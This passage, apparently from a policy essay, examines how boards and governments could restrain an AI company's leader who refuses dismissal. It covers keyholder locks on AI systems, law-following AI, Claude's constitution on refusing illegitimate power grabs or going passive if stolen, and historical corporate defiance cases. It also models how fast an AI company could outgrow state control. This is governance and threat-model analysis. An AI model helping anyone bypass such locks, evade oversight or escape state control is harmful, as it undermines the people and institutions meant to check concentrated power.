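Keyholders can restrain a leader more easily if the machines stop unless they vote to keep them running. When five of seven keyholders must agree to switch the machines off, a leader needs only three allies to keep them running. The leader needs five if the same majority must instead approve continued operation every week. Weekly approval also means that the machines stop if the keyholders are missing, frightened or unable to reach one another. It is safer against a coup but far too unreliable for a hospital's software, so a company would probably have to limit it to its most powerful systems.

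The keyholders should include people whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, because if all seven report to the chief executive, the lock slows down a rogue engineer but doesn't restrain the person in charge. Trustees could hold some keys, and a cloud provider or a public official could hold others. Government officials might use their keys to take the system for themselves, so it makes sense to give no single institution enough keys to act alone.

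Locks have technical limits too. They protect only the actions that engineers thought to include. Somebody has to maintain them, and Banerjee and Aarne's warning about executives who can override security controls applies to locks as well. Nor would a lock restrict a copy of the model on hardware without it. Locks are therefore most useful before anyone has made such a copy and while independent engineers can still inspect the system.

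### AI that obeys the law

Rules can restrain an AI's obedience as well as the people who give it orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, warns about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever employs them and will break the law when it suits that person. A human employee can refuse a criminal order and may go to prison for following it. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own, without necessarily giving them rights, and having developers design them to refuse illegal actions.

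AI designed to follow the law would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces staff. A leader could automate the whole engineering department without gaining a workforce that would forge records, blackmail directors or attack a government's computers. The AI would need only to interpret the law about as well as a competent lawyer and follow it. It would not have to share anyone's politics or judge what would be best for humanity.

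The proposal works better for crimes than for boardroom disputes, since an AI trained only to avoid crimes might still help a chief executive ignore a bylaw. But a dismissed chief executive who keeps using the company's systems after the directors have withdrawn access may be breaking the federal law against unauthorised computer access. A law-following AI would then have good reason to stop taking the executive's orders.

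The AI would first have to know that the dismissal was valid. The chief executive could claim that the directors never held a proper meeting, and could control the records the AI sees. A sensible rule would have the AI avoid irreversible actions for either side until it could verify a ruling from the Court of Chancery. The ruling would then direct the AI without police having to force anyone to type a password. This would require a secure way to deliver the ruling, built before the dispute began.

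The law can also be bad or change. A leader with enough political influence could obtain a statute or emergency order authorising their plan. O'Keefe and co-authors' design restrains people who break the law, so it offers little protection against a leader who can get the law changed first.

### Claude's instructions to refuse power grabs

Anthropic's standard goes somewhat beyond legality. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave and why. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help people concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is close to that in Forethought's coup report. People seizing power have needed "many hands", and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of them.

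Anthropic suggests judging legitimacy by how someone gains power, whether that power remains subject to real checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person acts openly. It lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society among the few things Claude must never do. A chief executive's refusal to leave would, by itself, fall well short of that, so Claude would have to use its judgement about whether to help.

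Another part of the constitution is more relevant to a disputed dismissal. It gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the people responsible for Claude disagree about safety. It also says Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. A passive AI would deprive a defiant executive of most of the workforce, though it would not return control of the company to the board.

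Executives normally run the official processes. The constitution would give Claude a reason to resist a chief executive who secretly bypassed them, but much less reason to resist one who took personal control of them while everything still looked normal. Anthropic acknowledges that its own official channels could misuse Claude and has said that it maintains internal mechanisms to prevent this, but outsiders need to know who can switch those mechanisms off.

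Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. If a small team could train another version of Claude with different instructions, a leader would not need the public version's help. Even a sincere instruction only describes what the training aims for, and developers cannot yet confirm that a model will follow it in a real struggle for control, when both sides have strong reasons to deceive the model.

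### Who can rewrite the rules

Charter rules are comparatively hard to change quietly. In Delaware, the board must normally propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares gets its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. Anthropic's founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% to remove the trust from the charter if a board that the trust controls objects. They would need the trust's agreement or the special route that Mowshowitz describes.

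Contracts with officials can be changed faster. Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would be weighing a future danger against jobs and tax revenue that voters can already see. A company can also look for a more accommodating state, as SpaceX did when it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

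Rules inside the technology are the easiest to rewrite. A charter amendment leaves a public record, whereas a developer can change a model's instructions whenever it trains a new version, and may change a lock in an ordinary software update. These rules would also matter most in the hours after a leader is dismissed. A company that took the problem seriously would make them as hard to change as the charter. It could require the trustees' consent before anyone changed whom the AI obeys or who holds the keys, and let outside engineers check that the running system matched what the trustees had approved.

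No publicly known charter provision gives Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation that kind of technical veto. They exercise their powers mainly through directors, who depend on staff to carry out their decisions. If AI replaces most of those staff before the veto exists, the board may have to rely on AI systems the chief executive controls to install it.

Founders are most willing to accept limits early, when they need recruits and investors and cannot be sure who will end up in charge. Later, the people a new rule would restrain have more say in writing it. Anthropic's co-founders had no special majority of the general vote until the company went public, at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The trust kept its four seats in that reorganisation, but the founders gained votes.

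## Evidence: what happened when leaders defied or obeyed their boards

Executives have refused to leave before, using their control of company stamps, office keys and factories rather than AI. Their cases partly test the pessimists' starting premise that a company's rules restrain its leaders only as far as someone can enforce them. If the premise is right, leaders should mostly give way where a court or regulator can reach them, and some should hold out where none can or will.

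### Arm China and the company seal

Arm, a British chip designer, sells its designs in China through a joint venture called Arm China. When the venture started in 2018, Arm kept 49% and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu took the rest. On June 4, 2020, the board voted to remove Allen Wu, the venture's chairman and chief executive. The vote was seven to one, according to TechNode (2021). Arm and Hopu both accused Wu of failing to disclose conflicts of interest, so the dispute was not simply between foreign and Chinese owners.

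Wu refused to go. He held the company's registered seal, often called a chop, which Chinese companies stamp on documents to make them official. He was also its legal representative, the person named in the government's register who can act on the company's behalf. According to Caixin's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020), the seal would let him block changes to the registration. The board therefore could not easily register a successor without help from Wu or the local government.

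Wu also disputed the vote. Under Chinese company law the chairman normally calls board meetings, and Wu was the chairman. A lawyer quoted by Caixin said that large shareholders or a third of the directors can also request a meeting, and that the directors can hold it without the chairman if he does not respond. Wu's objection looks weak, but he did not need to win in court while the register still listed him.

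ZDNet's *Arm’s fired China JV CEO refuses to leave* relayed a Bloomberg report that Wu had hired his own security team and that Arm's representatives could not enter the premises. Pan's *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues* reported that Arm complained in July 2020 that he was blocking its technical communication with Chinese chip designers. TechNode mentions an allegation that he paid his legal bills from the venture's bank account, which would mean the company was funding its dismissed chief executive's fight against its own board.

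Arm had some leverage because it owned the designs that the venture, Arm China, sold, but cutting off the venture to dislodge Wu would also have cut off Arm's income from it. In its 2023 share prospectus, Arm told investors that substantially all its Chinese revenue came through its licensing agreement with the venture. Arm China was its largest customer and supplied 18% of its total revenue in the year to March 2022, when Wu was still in charge. A state that relied on an AI company's systems would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

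Wu stayed in charge for almost 23 months. By September 2020, the owners had asked regulators in Shenzhen for a replacement seal, but the register did not change until April 28, 2022, when it named Liu Renchen, a member of the city's political advisory committee, as legal representative. Shenzhen also issued a new business licence and a new seal, according to Pan in *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO*. Eric Chen, who had led negotiations with the Chinese government for SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner, became joint chief executive with Liu.

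Wu's side kept contesting the change. Arm China's WeChat account posted a letter that it said more than 430 staff had signed, declaring that they still saw Wu as their leader (Goh and Lee, 2022). In an email quoted in Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*, Wu said that the board had never met to approve the change. He and entities he controlled also filed several lawsuits in China. By the time of the prospectus, trial courts had ruled for Arm China in every case they had decided, though appeals were still possible.

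The staff letter is hard to interpret because Wu may still have controlled the account that published it. Even if all 430 signatures were sincere, the letter helped him far less than OpenAI's employees helped Altman in 2023. By the time it appeared, the Shenzhen authorities had told banks, customers and courts whom to deal with, and the old company seal had lost its force.

Nobody outside the government knows why this took so long. TechNode reports speculation that senior officials were backing Wu, but adds that this cannot be verified. Officials may equally have been slow, or reluctant to take sides in a sensitive industry. A board in the same position has to wait without knowing which explanation is true.

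The owners did not recover full control. A month before the register changed, Arm moved its whole stake to a SoftBank subsidiary. Arm warned in its prospectus that neither company controlled the venture's operations and that SoftBank could appoint only a minority of the directors. Arm had previously had trouble getting timely payments and accurate information from the venture, though it said these problems had no material effect on its own business. The defiance was long but fairly mild, and most of the business continued during it.

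### Nexperia and the limits of a Dutch court

Shenzhen's government could decide who ran Arm China because the venture was registered there. No single government has that power over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded Wingtech. The order took effect at headquarters, but the Chinese unit stopped following instructions from there. More than a year later the dispute was still unresolved.

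This dispute differs from a chief executive defying a board because two groups each claim the right to give orders, and each looks to a different state for support. Wingtech owns Nexperia, and in its view the Dutch authorities have taken the company from its lawful owner. Managers in China who ignore headquarters can therefore say that they are siding with the shareholder.

Each side also controlled part of production. Headquarters supplied silicon wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, assembled and tested the chips. The head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The Chinese unit began looking for other suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, after the wafers stopped arriving.

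Nexperia's Chinese unit seems to have found another supply of wafers after the Dutch cutoff. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, quotes the unit's top executive as saying that it began mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff. The report appeared in Chinese state media, and the executive had every reason to make the recovery sound easy. But Nexperia's own lawsuit supports the executive's account. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain in China. The two sides disagree about who is to blame, but both say the Chinese unit built an alternative.

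This case counts against the view that leaders depend on others' cooperation. Headquarters seemed to have a strong check on the Chinese unit, since a chip plant cannot work without wafers. The check caused real trouble, but it also gave the unit a reason to find substitutes, and it weakened once the unit had them.

Nexperia's headquarters has meanwhile struggled to learn what its Chinese subsidiaries are doing. Its officials can demand the subsidiaries' accounts, but these are in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) describes the company sending Wingtech's auditor extensive information without getting the Chinese units' figures in return.

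Managers in China may also risk being sued if they obey the Dutch court. Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls "discriminatory restrictive measures" (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law uses the same phrase and lets Chinese companies sue people who implement such measures against them. A manager in Dongguan who followed the Dutch court's orders could therefore be sued in a Chinese court, and that risk makes the threat of contempt much less effective.

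In July 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the Chinese and Dutch governments had agreed to help Nexperia and Wingtech resolve their dispute through consultation (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). A Dutch court later ordered Wingtech not to interfere with the officials it had appointed to oversee Nexperia. By mid-November, those officials were preparing to ask investors whether they wanted a majority or minority stake (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*). The officials denied planning to divide the company, but Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations. Nexperia is already divided in practice, and a split would formalize that division.

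An AI company that spread its data centres across several countries, as Bostrom recommends, could break apart in the same way. Local managers backed by a host government could keep the board from controlling a site. They might not need 11 months to find new suppliers, because a copied model keeps working without deliveries from headquarters, at least until it falls too far behind newer models.

### Russian company law for weak courts

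The Dutch court's orders had no effect across the border. In Russia in the 1990s, shareholders could not rely on the courts even within the country. Two American law professors, Reinier Kraakman and Bernard Black, helped draft a model company law for these conditions, and it became the basis of Russia's law on joint-stock companies.

The professors explained their reasoning soon afterwards in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (Kraakman and Black, 1996). They argued that laws copied from rich countries would not suit an economy in which many companies had a controlling owner and courts, markets and business customs did little to restrain that owner. They wanted large outside shareholders to be able to protect themselves through company procedures, relying on judges as little as possible.

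One of their devices was compulsory cumulative voting. In an ordinary board election, an owner with 51% of the votes can fill every seat. Under cumulative voting, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can give all of those votes to one candidate. Suppose a company has 100 shares and nine board seats, and an outside investor owns 11 shares. The investor has 99 votes and puts them all on one person. The controlling owner has 801 votes, which come to only 89 each if spread over nine candidates, so the investor's candidate wins a seat. With D seats to fill, a shareholder can be certain of one by holding more than this fraction of the votes:

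1 / (D + 1)

For a nine-member board, that means any stake above 10%. The investor can elect a director without having to persuade a judge that the majority has behaved unfairly. That director can see the company's papers and ask questions.

The law also required both the board and the shareholders to approve self-interested deals. A manager who wanted the company to sell its oil cheaply to the manager's own trading firm would need both approvals. Again, no court would have to work out the right price for the oil.

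These rules leave courts with less work, but somebody still has to keep an honest list of shareholders, count the votes correctly and cancel any deal that managers never put to a vote. If insiders can skip those steps without consequences, they can get their way without winning the vote.

Four years later, Kraakman and Black returned to the subject with Anna Tarassova in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000). They said they had been among those who hoped rapid privatisation would revive Russia's economy, but it did not. Managers and controlling shareholders enriched themselves on a huge scale through deals with their own companies. The government had made this worse by selling control of its largest enterprises cheaply to dishonest buyers, who then used their wealth to corrupt officials and block reforms that might have restrained them. Heavy taxes, organised crime and a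 hostile bureaucracy also left honest owners with little to gain from improving a business.

Russia's experience with its 1996 company law suggests that clever rules cannot replace enforcement, but it was an unusually harsh test. Mass privatisation ran from 1992 to 1994, and by the time the law took effect, insiders already controlled most of the companies whose leaders it was supposed to restrain. Nobody can say how much more they would have taken without the law, because there is no comparable case in which it was absent.

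Weak courts may not explain everything, either. Control of a large Russian oil or metals company was an enormous prize, and people take bigger risks for bigger prizes. The same rules and courts might have been enough to settle fights over ordinary factories. An AI company can write its rules while courts still work, but the prize for breaking them could be larger than any in Russia.

### TransPerfect and the daily fine

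Delaware's Court of Chancery intervened forcefully in the fight over TransPerfect, a translation company that Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting founded in 1992. They ran it together as chief executives and each held one of the two board seats, but by 2014 they could not work together. In 2015 the court appointed the lawyer Robert Pincus as custodian, with the power to break ties on the board and instructions to sell the company.

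Shawe fought the appointment and lost. He also had to pay $7.1 million of Elting's legal fees because of his misconduct during the litigation. But he won the court's auction and bought Elting's half of the company for $385 million. The February 2018 order approving the sale kept all further disputes connected with the case in the Court of Chancery.

The following year, the company disobeyed the court. Pincus had billed it $65,203.85 in fees, which the court approved. TransPerfect, by then a Nevada company, sued him over the fees in a Nevada court on August 13, 2019. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus* (Traynor, 2022), the Court of Chancery held both Shawe and the company in contempt on October 17 and set a fine of $30,000 for each day the Nevada suit continued. TransPerfect dropped the suit the day before the fine would have begun.

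The court also ordered payment of the $1,148,291 that the Nevada suit had cost Pincus. The company missed the May 2021 deadline and finished paying that autumn, after Pincus had asked for another contempt finding. It later sued in New York, again violating the court's orders. Morris James' *Chancery Discharges Custodian in TransPerfect Litigation, Denies Contempt Motion* explains that the company escaped punishment that time because it agreed to pause the case and refiled its claims in Delaware. Each time, TransPerfect backed down when it risked a penalty.

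Nevada gave the company no real protection. The Nevada court paused the suit on October 8, more than a week before the contempt ruling. Moving a company from one American state to another changes the law that governs its internal affairs, but it does not give the company a government willing to protect it from the first state's judges. Wingtech's managers in China were in a much stronger position.

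In June 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding against TransPerfect but reversed the one against Shawe. Although he owned 99% of the company and was its only chief executive, the lower court had not specifically found that he was responsible for the Nevada suit. For a board facing a rogue leader, the need for that finding matters more than the size of the fine. Personal responsibility is easy to prove when a dismissed chief executive refuses to leave the office, but if subordinates or AI systems defy the board, a judge may need much more evidence of who told them to.

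The case is weaker evidence about boards than the large sums suggest, because Shawe's company was resisting a court's orders and no board was trying to dismiss him. He had already won the company, which he cared about most, and a lawsuit over about $65,000 in fees was much easier to abandon.

### Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, had much more to lose. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI and was the world's most valuable company for much of 2026. Huang resigned in November, soon after the board began investigating a personal relationship that had raised national security concerns.

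Huang had no obvious way to stay if the directors wanted him out, because Nvidia has a single class of shares and he held under 4% of the votes. In *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, Whitehead and Nash (2026) give this as the main reason he remained accountable to an independent board. They contrast him with Musk, who holds about 91.6% of the SpaceX shares that carry the power to remove him.

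The votes explain why Huang would probably have lost a fight, but not why the board acted when it did. Only days earlier, Sonnenfeld and Tian had criticised the directors for apparently accepting Huang's assurances about a customer suspected of helping China get around chip restrictions. A short seller had published allegations about the relationship in May. By November, senior Republicans were demanding Huang's resignation, and the directors faced a possible oversight suit.

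The board's influence cannot be separated from this other pressure. Huang also resigned before any public vote to dismiss him, so it is unclear what he would have done if he had wanted to fight. His case does show that running a company on which the whole AI industry depends is not enough to keep a chief executive in office. The power that came from Nvidia's chips belonged to the company and gave Huang no separate means of resisting its directors.

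Boards may find it harder to influence other founders. Whitehead and Nash suggest that the Nvidia board's intervention may mark the end of a period in corporate governance, especially at the leading AI companies, because more founders now keep voting control.

### Where defiance lasted

| Dispute | What the resisting side held | How long it resisted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm China | The seal, the registration and the premises | Almost 23 months | Shenzhen registered a successor |
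| Nexperia | Chinese factories and records | More than a year so far | Unresolved |
| TransPerfect | 99% of the shares, but no friendly court | About two months for the Nevada suit | The threat of a daily fine |
| Nvidia | Under 4% of the votes | No open defiance | Huang resigned |

Defiance lasted where the resisting side held something the others needed and no authority was both able and willing to take it away. Wu held the company seal, and officials in Shenzhen left the company register unchanged. Nexperia's Chinese managers controlled factories in China, where Dutch courts could not enforce their orders. In Russia, insiders controlled the companies and used the money they made from them to weaken the officials who might have stopped them.

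These few disputes were chosen because they are striking and bear on the argument, so they cannot show how often leaders defy boards. Chief executives who leave quietly after losing a vote rarely make the news. The sample also lacks the case that would best test the premise, a leader whom no court could compel. Huang and TransPerfect gave way when courts could have forced them to, so we don't know what they would have done if nobody could. If a leader beyond the reach of every court obeyed a board anyway, that would count against the premise.

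None of these leaders had a decisive capability either. Wu had security guards, but no force comparable to the East India Company's army, and a city government ended his resistance with a registration, a licence and a new stamp. His case is therefore better evidence about hesitant officials than about overpowered ones. An American AI company's board might have an easier time than Arm did, because it could go straight to a fast and experienced court in its own country.

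But Wu's seal protected him only because the authorities recognised it, so Shenzhen could make it worthless by issuing another. The Dongguan plant protected its managers differently, because it kept making chips whatever a Dutch court said about who was in charge. The passwords that control an AI system are more like the plant, because they keep working until someone with access changes them.

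## Evidence: whether a company can outgrow the state

None of those executives commanded more force than the government they faced. The East India Company, a London trading firm that came to rule much of India, had a larger army than Britain's, but Parliament still brought it under control. To do the same to an AI company, a government would need to be able to overpower it, be willing to try, and learn of the danger early enough to act.

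### An army larger than Britain's

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and its first soldiers guarded trading posts. In 1757 Robert Clive led its troops to victory over the ruler of Bengal. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This revenue paid for an army that could take more territory, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*. The encyclopedia's article *East India Company* puts that army at about 260,000 men in 1803, twice the size of the British Army. The National Army Museum gives a figure of 250,000 for the early 19th century.

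The directors in London had only loose control over this army. A letter to Calcutta took around six months by sea, so they often learned of a war too late to forbid it. Their employees in India were also making money for themselves. According to New World Encyclopedia's *East India Company*, they could earn vast sums, far more than their counterparts at home. An employee who expected to retire rich in a few years had little reason to fear a reprimand that arrived a year late. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought expensive wars that the directors did not want, and it took them years to get rid of him.

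Distance gave the company's men in Calcutta the kind of evasion that a chief executive could get from fast-moving AI.

### How Parliament regained control

Parliament gained its first real power over the East India Company when the company, close to bankruptcy in 1772, asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. According to History Hit's *What Brought Down the East India Company?*, the act treated the company as a political body subject to Parliament. It set up a governor-general and council in Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta. It also made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India, so the government no longer had to rely on rumour.

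The act did not work well. In 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the directors should recall Warren Hastings, the governor-general. The directors agreed, but the company's rules let shareholders overrule them, and the shareholders voted to keep him. He stayed until 1785. Parliament impeached Hastings after he came home, but the trial lasted seven years and ended in his acquittal.

The India Act of 1784 closed this gap. It created a Board of Control, led by ministers, that could direct the company's government and armies in India. The king could recall any of the company's officials, and shareholders could no longer overturn a decision of the directors that the Board had approved. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. They now had more power over their shareholders and their employees in India, but less independence from the government.

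The company tested the new arrangement a few years later by objecting to the cost of royal regiments that ministers were sending to India. Parliament passed another act in 1788 to make the company pay. After that, ministers could reopen the terms whenever the company's charter came up for renewal, about every twenty years. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and most of its remaining commercial business in 1833.

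Parliament had this leverage because the company depended on Britain for nearly everything except soldiers. Its directors lived in London. Its officers were British, and most hoped to retire with their money to Britain, where courts could reach both. The company needed the Royal Navy in wartime, and its own army cost more than it could comfortably afford. In 1803 the company's Indian revenues were about £13.5 million and its expenses about £14 million, so it needed lenders, the most important of which was the government.

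In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled. According to Cartwright's *Fall of the East India Company*, the Crown replaced the directors as rulers of British India the following year, and Parliament dissolved the company in 1874. The directors did not order anyone to resist, but some of the company's European soldiers protested when the government transferred them to the Crown without asking them or paying a new enlistment bounty. The government let about 10,000 of them go home.

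Parliament passed its first act in 1773, but it took 11 years to pass one that worked and 85 years to take over the company completely. Both acts came before the company's army reached its 1803 size, and by then ministers had a say in what the army did. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can control a company that is still growing, but weaker evidence that it can overcome one that is already stronger than the state. The army was also too far away to march on London, whereas an AI company's most dangerous systems might be able to reach a government's computers from anywhere.

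### How long a company would take to catch up

Parliament could afford to spend 11 years on a mistake because the East India Company grew slowly. How much time would a government have with an AI company? Suppose a company starts with resources equal to a share s of the state's. The company's resources multiply by F each year and the state's by G. After t years the company has caught up if s × Fᵗ equals Gᵗ, and solving for t gives:

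t = ln(1/s) / (ln F − ln G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the table assumes that the state's resources grow 3% a year. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November share sale is a little over 1% of the US federal government's annual spending, and Anthropic can spend it only once.

| Company's starting share | Company grows 50% a year | Company doubles every year | Company doubles every quarter |
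|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.4 years | 10.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 12.3 years | 6.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 6.1 years | 3.5 years | 0.8 years |

A company's growth rate matters much more than its starting size. A company that doubled every year would be about 2,000 times larger after eleven years, and it would catch up with the state only about three and a half years later if it started at a tenth of the size. The last row of the table shows how long officials would have to act if they began to worry when a company reached a tenth of the state's resources. They would have three and a half years if it doubled yearly and ten months if it doubled quarterly.

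The formula leaves out the state's power to tax a company that grows inside its borders. Suppose resources are measured as yearly income and the state takes a fraction τ of the company's income. The tax reduces what the company keeps and adds to what the state has, so to match the state, the company's pre-tax income must reach 1 / (1 − 2τ) times what the state collects from everyone else. At 21%, the federal rate on corporate profits, that is about 1.7 times. The tax delays the company by about ten months if it doubles every year, but by only ten weeks if it doubles every quarter. If the state took half or more, the company would never catch up. In practice the delay would be shorter, because a company that spends everything on growth has little profit to tax.

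Quarterly doubling would be unprecedented for a company this large. The table includes it because some forecasts of an intelligence explosion imply something like it, and the argument that leaders could escape state control mostly concerns that scenario.

### Why resources are not force

The East India Company had more soldiers than the British Army but still obeyed Parliament. North Korea deters an American attack despite its tiny economy. Matching a state's resources is therefore not enough to defeat it, and an actor can sometimes hold a state off with fewer resources.

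A company would have to turn its money into something that could stop the police or the army. The United States has spent decades building up warheads, satellites, bases and trained troops, and a company that started buying weapons openly would invite a raid long before it had enough. Cyberattacks are the more likely route, because an AI company already owns most of what it needs for them. If it could disable the few systems that officials would use against it, it would not need to match the federal budget. No one knows whether AI could do that reliably against a well-resourced government that had been warned.

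Physical growth also requires things that a company cannot make for itself. Suppose a company with one gigawatt of data centres, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, grew a hundredfold. If its electricity use grew in step, it would need 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. Quarterly doubling would take it there in under two years, which would require land, power lines and permits faster than anyone has ever supplied them. Officials could slow the company down by working at their usual pace. They could also use export controls or emergency powers, though they would first have to decide that the company was a threat.

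Forethought expects the leading AGI project to be more powerful if its intelligence explosion can happen without third parties. It also thinks foreign governments might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips to get access to a project's trained models. It has government projects in mind, but a private company would be at least as exposed. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where factories use machines that only one Dutch company makes, so foreign governments, as well as Washington, could cut off an American company's chip supply.

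But a company could also improve its software on the chips it already has, and no one can withhold a better algorithm. Limits on land, power and chips therefore restrain a leader who needs factories and robots much more than one who needs only a better model. Which of these the leader needs probably matters more than the growth rate.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The American government readily confronted an AI company in 2026, though over a contract rather than a defiant chief executive. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk on February 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and allowed six months for another provider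 to take over the company's work. President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic filed two cases in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's directive. In Washington, Anthropic challenged a designation made under another statute. The appeals court refused in April to pause that designation while the case continued, though the judges thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

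Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, in *Judge*). She also concluded that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a threat, which was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

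A week later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). This may be because Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation. The ruling also did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. MeriTalk reports that by June, roughly four months after the order, the department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology.

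Anthropic won in court but still lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon could act because it had an alternative in OpenAI, which made its own deal with the department within hours of the designation. But the switch still took months, during which the military was using products from a company it had publicly called dangerous. If Anthropic's leaders had wanted to exploit that dependence, their opportunity would have come during those months.

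The ruling helps a board because courts that protect a company from a vindictive government also protect its directors' choice of chief executive. But it also hurts the board, because a leader who really was dangerous could use the same courts to delay the government. Anthropic got a temporary order within weeks of suing, and an official who wanted to seize a company's computers would have to expect a similar order.

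### The models that went offline in an evening

The Commerce Department's export-control letter worked much faster. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company believed the matter was a misunderstanding. Anthropic also said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling.

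Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, repeats a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the order came. He obeyed the order, as most executives would. The Commerce Department then let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 it sent a second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which dropped the licence requirement altogether, and both models were back by July 1.

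In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and that investors would have worried about a government able to switch off its products at will. Its rival OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat behind the request to OpenAI.

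The government needed only a letter, and no police, to control Anthropic, a company worth nearly $1 trillion. The letter worked because Anthropic had a lawful business to lose, with customers, contracts and an upcoming share sale. The company's size made it easier to control because it had more at stake. A chief executive who was months from a decisive capability and cared about nothing else would have had much less to lose. The government also did not ask Anthropic to stop developing the models' successors.

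### The launches nobody else could do

The government was more hesitant with SpaceX. On June 5, 2025, after Elon Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews regularly to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, but Trump did not.

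The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts for possible cuts and decided that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Boeing's competing crew capsule had serious problems on its test flight in 2024, and SpaceX was launching most of the country's military satellites. Officials encouraged other rocket companies to move faster, which is a sensible way to reduce dependence on SpaceX but takes years.

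SpaceX was worth about $400 billion that summer, less than half of Anthropic's valuation a year later. The government was nevertheless more careful with SpaceX than with Anthropic, because the Pentagon could replace Claude with a rival model in months and nobody could replace Dragon that quickly. Dependence therefore has less to do with a company's size than with how long its customers would need to replace it. An AI company could become hard to confront if its model were clearly better than any other for a year or two, or if it built the model so deeply into an agency's work that even an equally good replacement would take a long time to install.

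Musk's retreat is a reminder that SpaceX also depended on the government, which paid it billions of dollars and had to approve its launches. Neither side carried out its threat, so the episode can't show who would have won. It was also a quarrel between politicians, and the state never asked SpaceX to obey a court. But if SpaceX's directors had been trying to remove Musk that week and had needed federal help, officials would first have wanted to know whether launches would continue, because they had just decided that they could not do without the company.

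### Audits that report to the board

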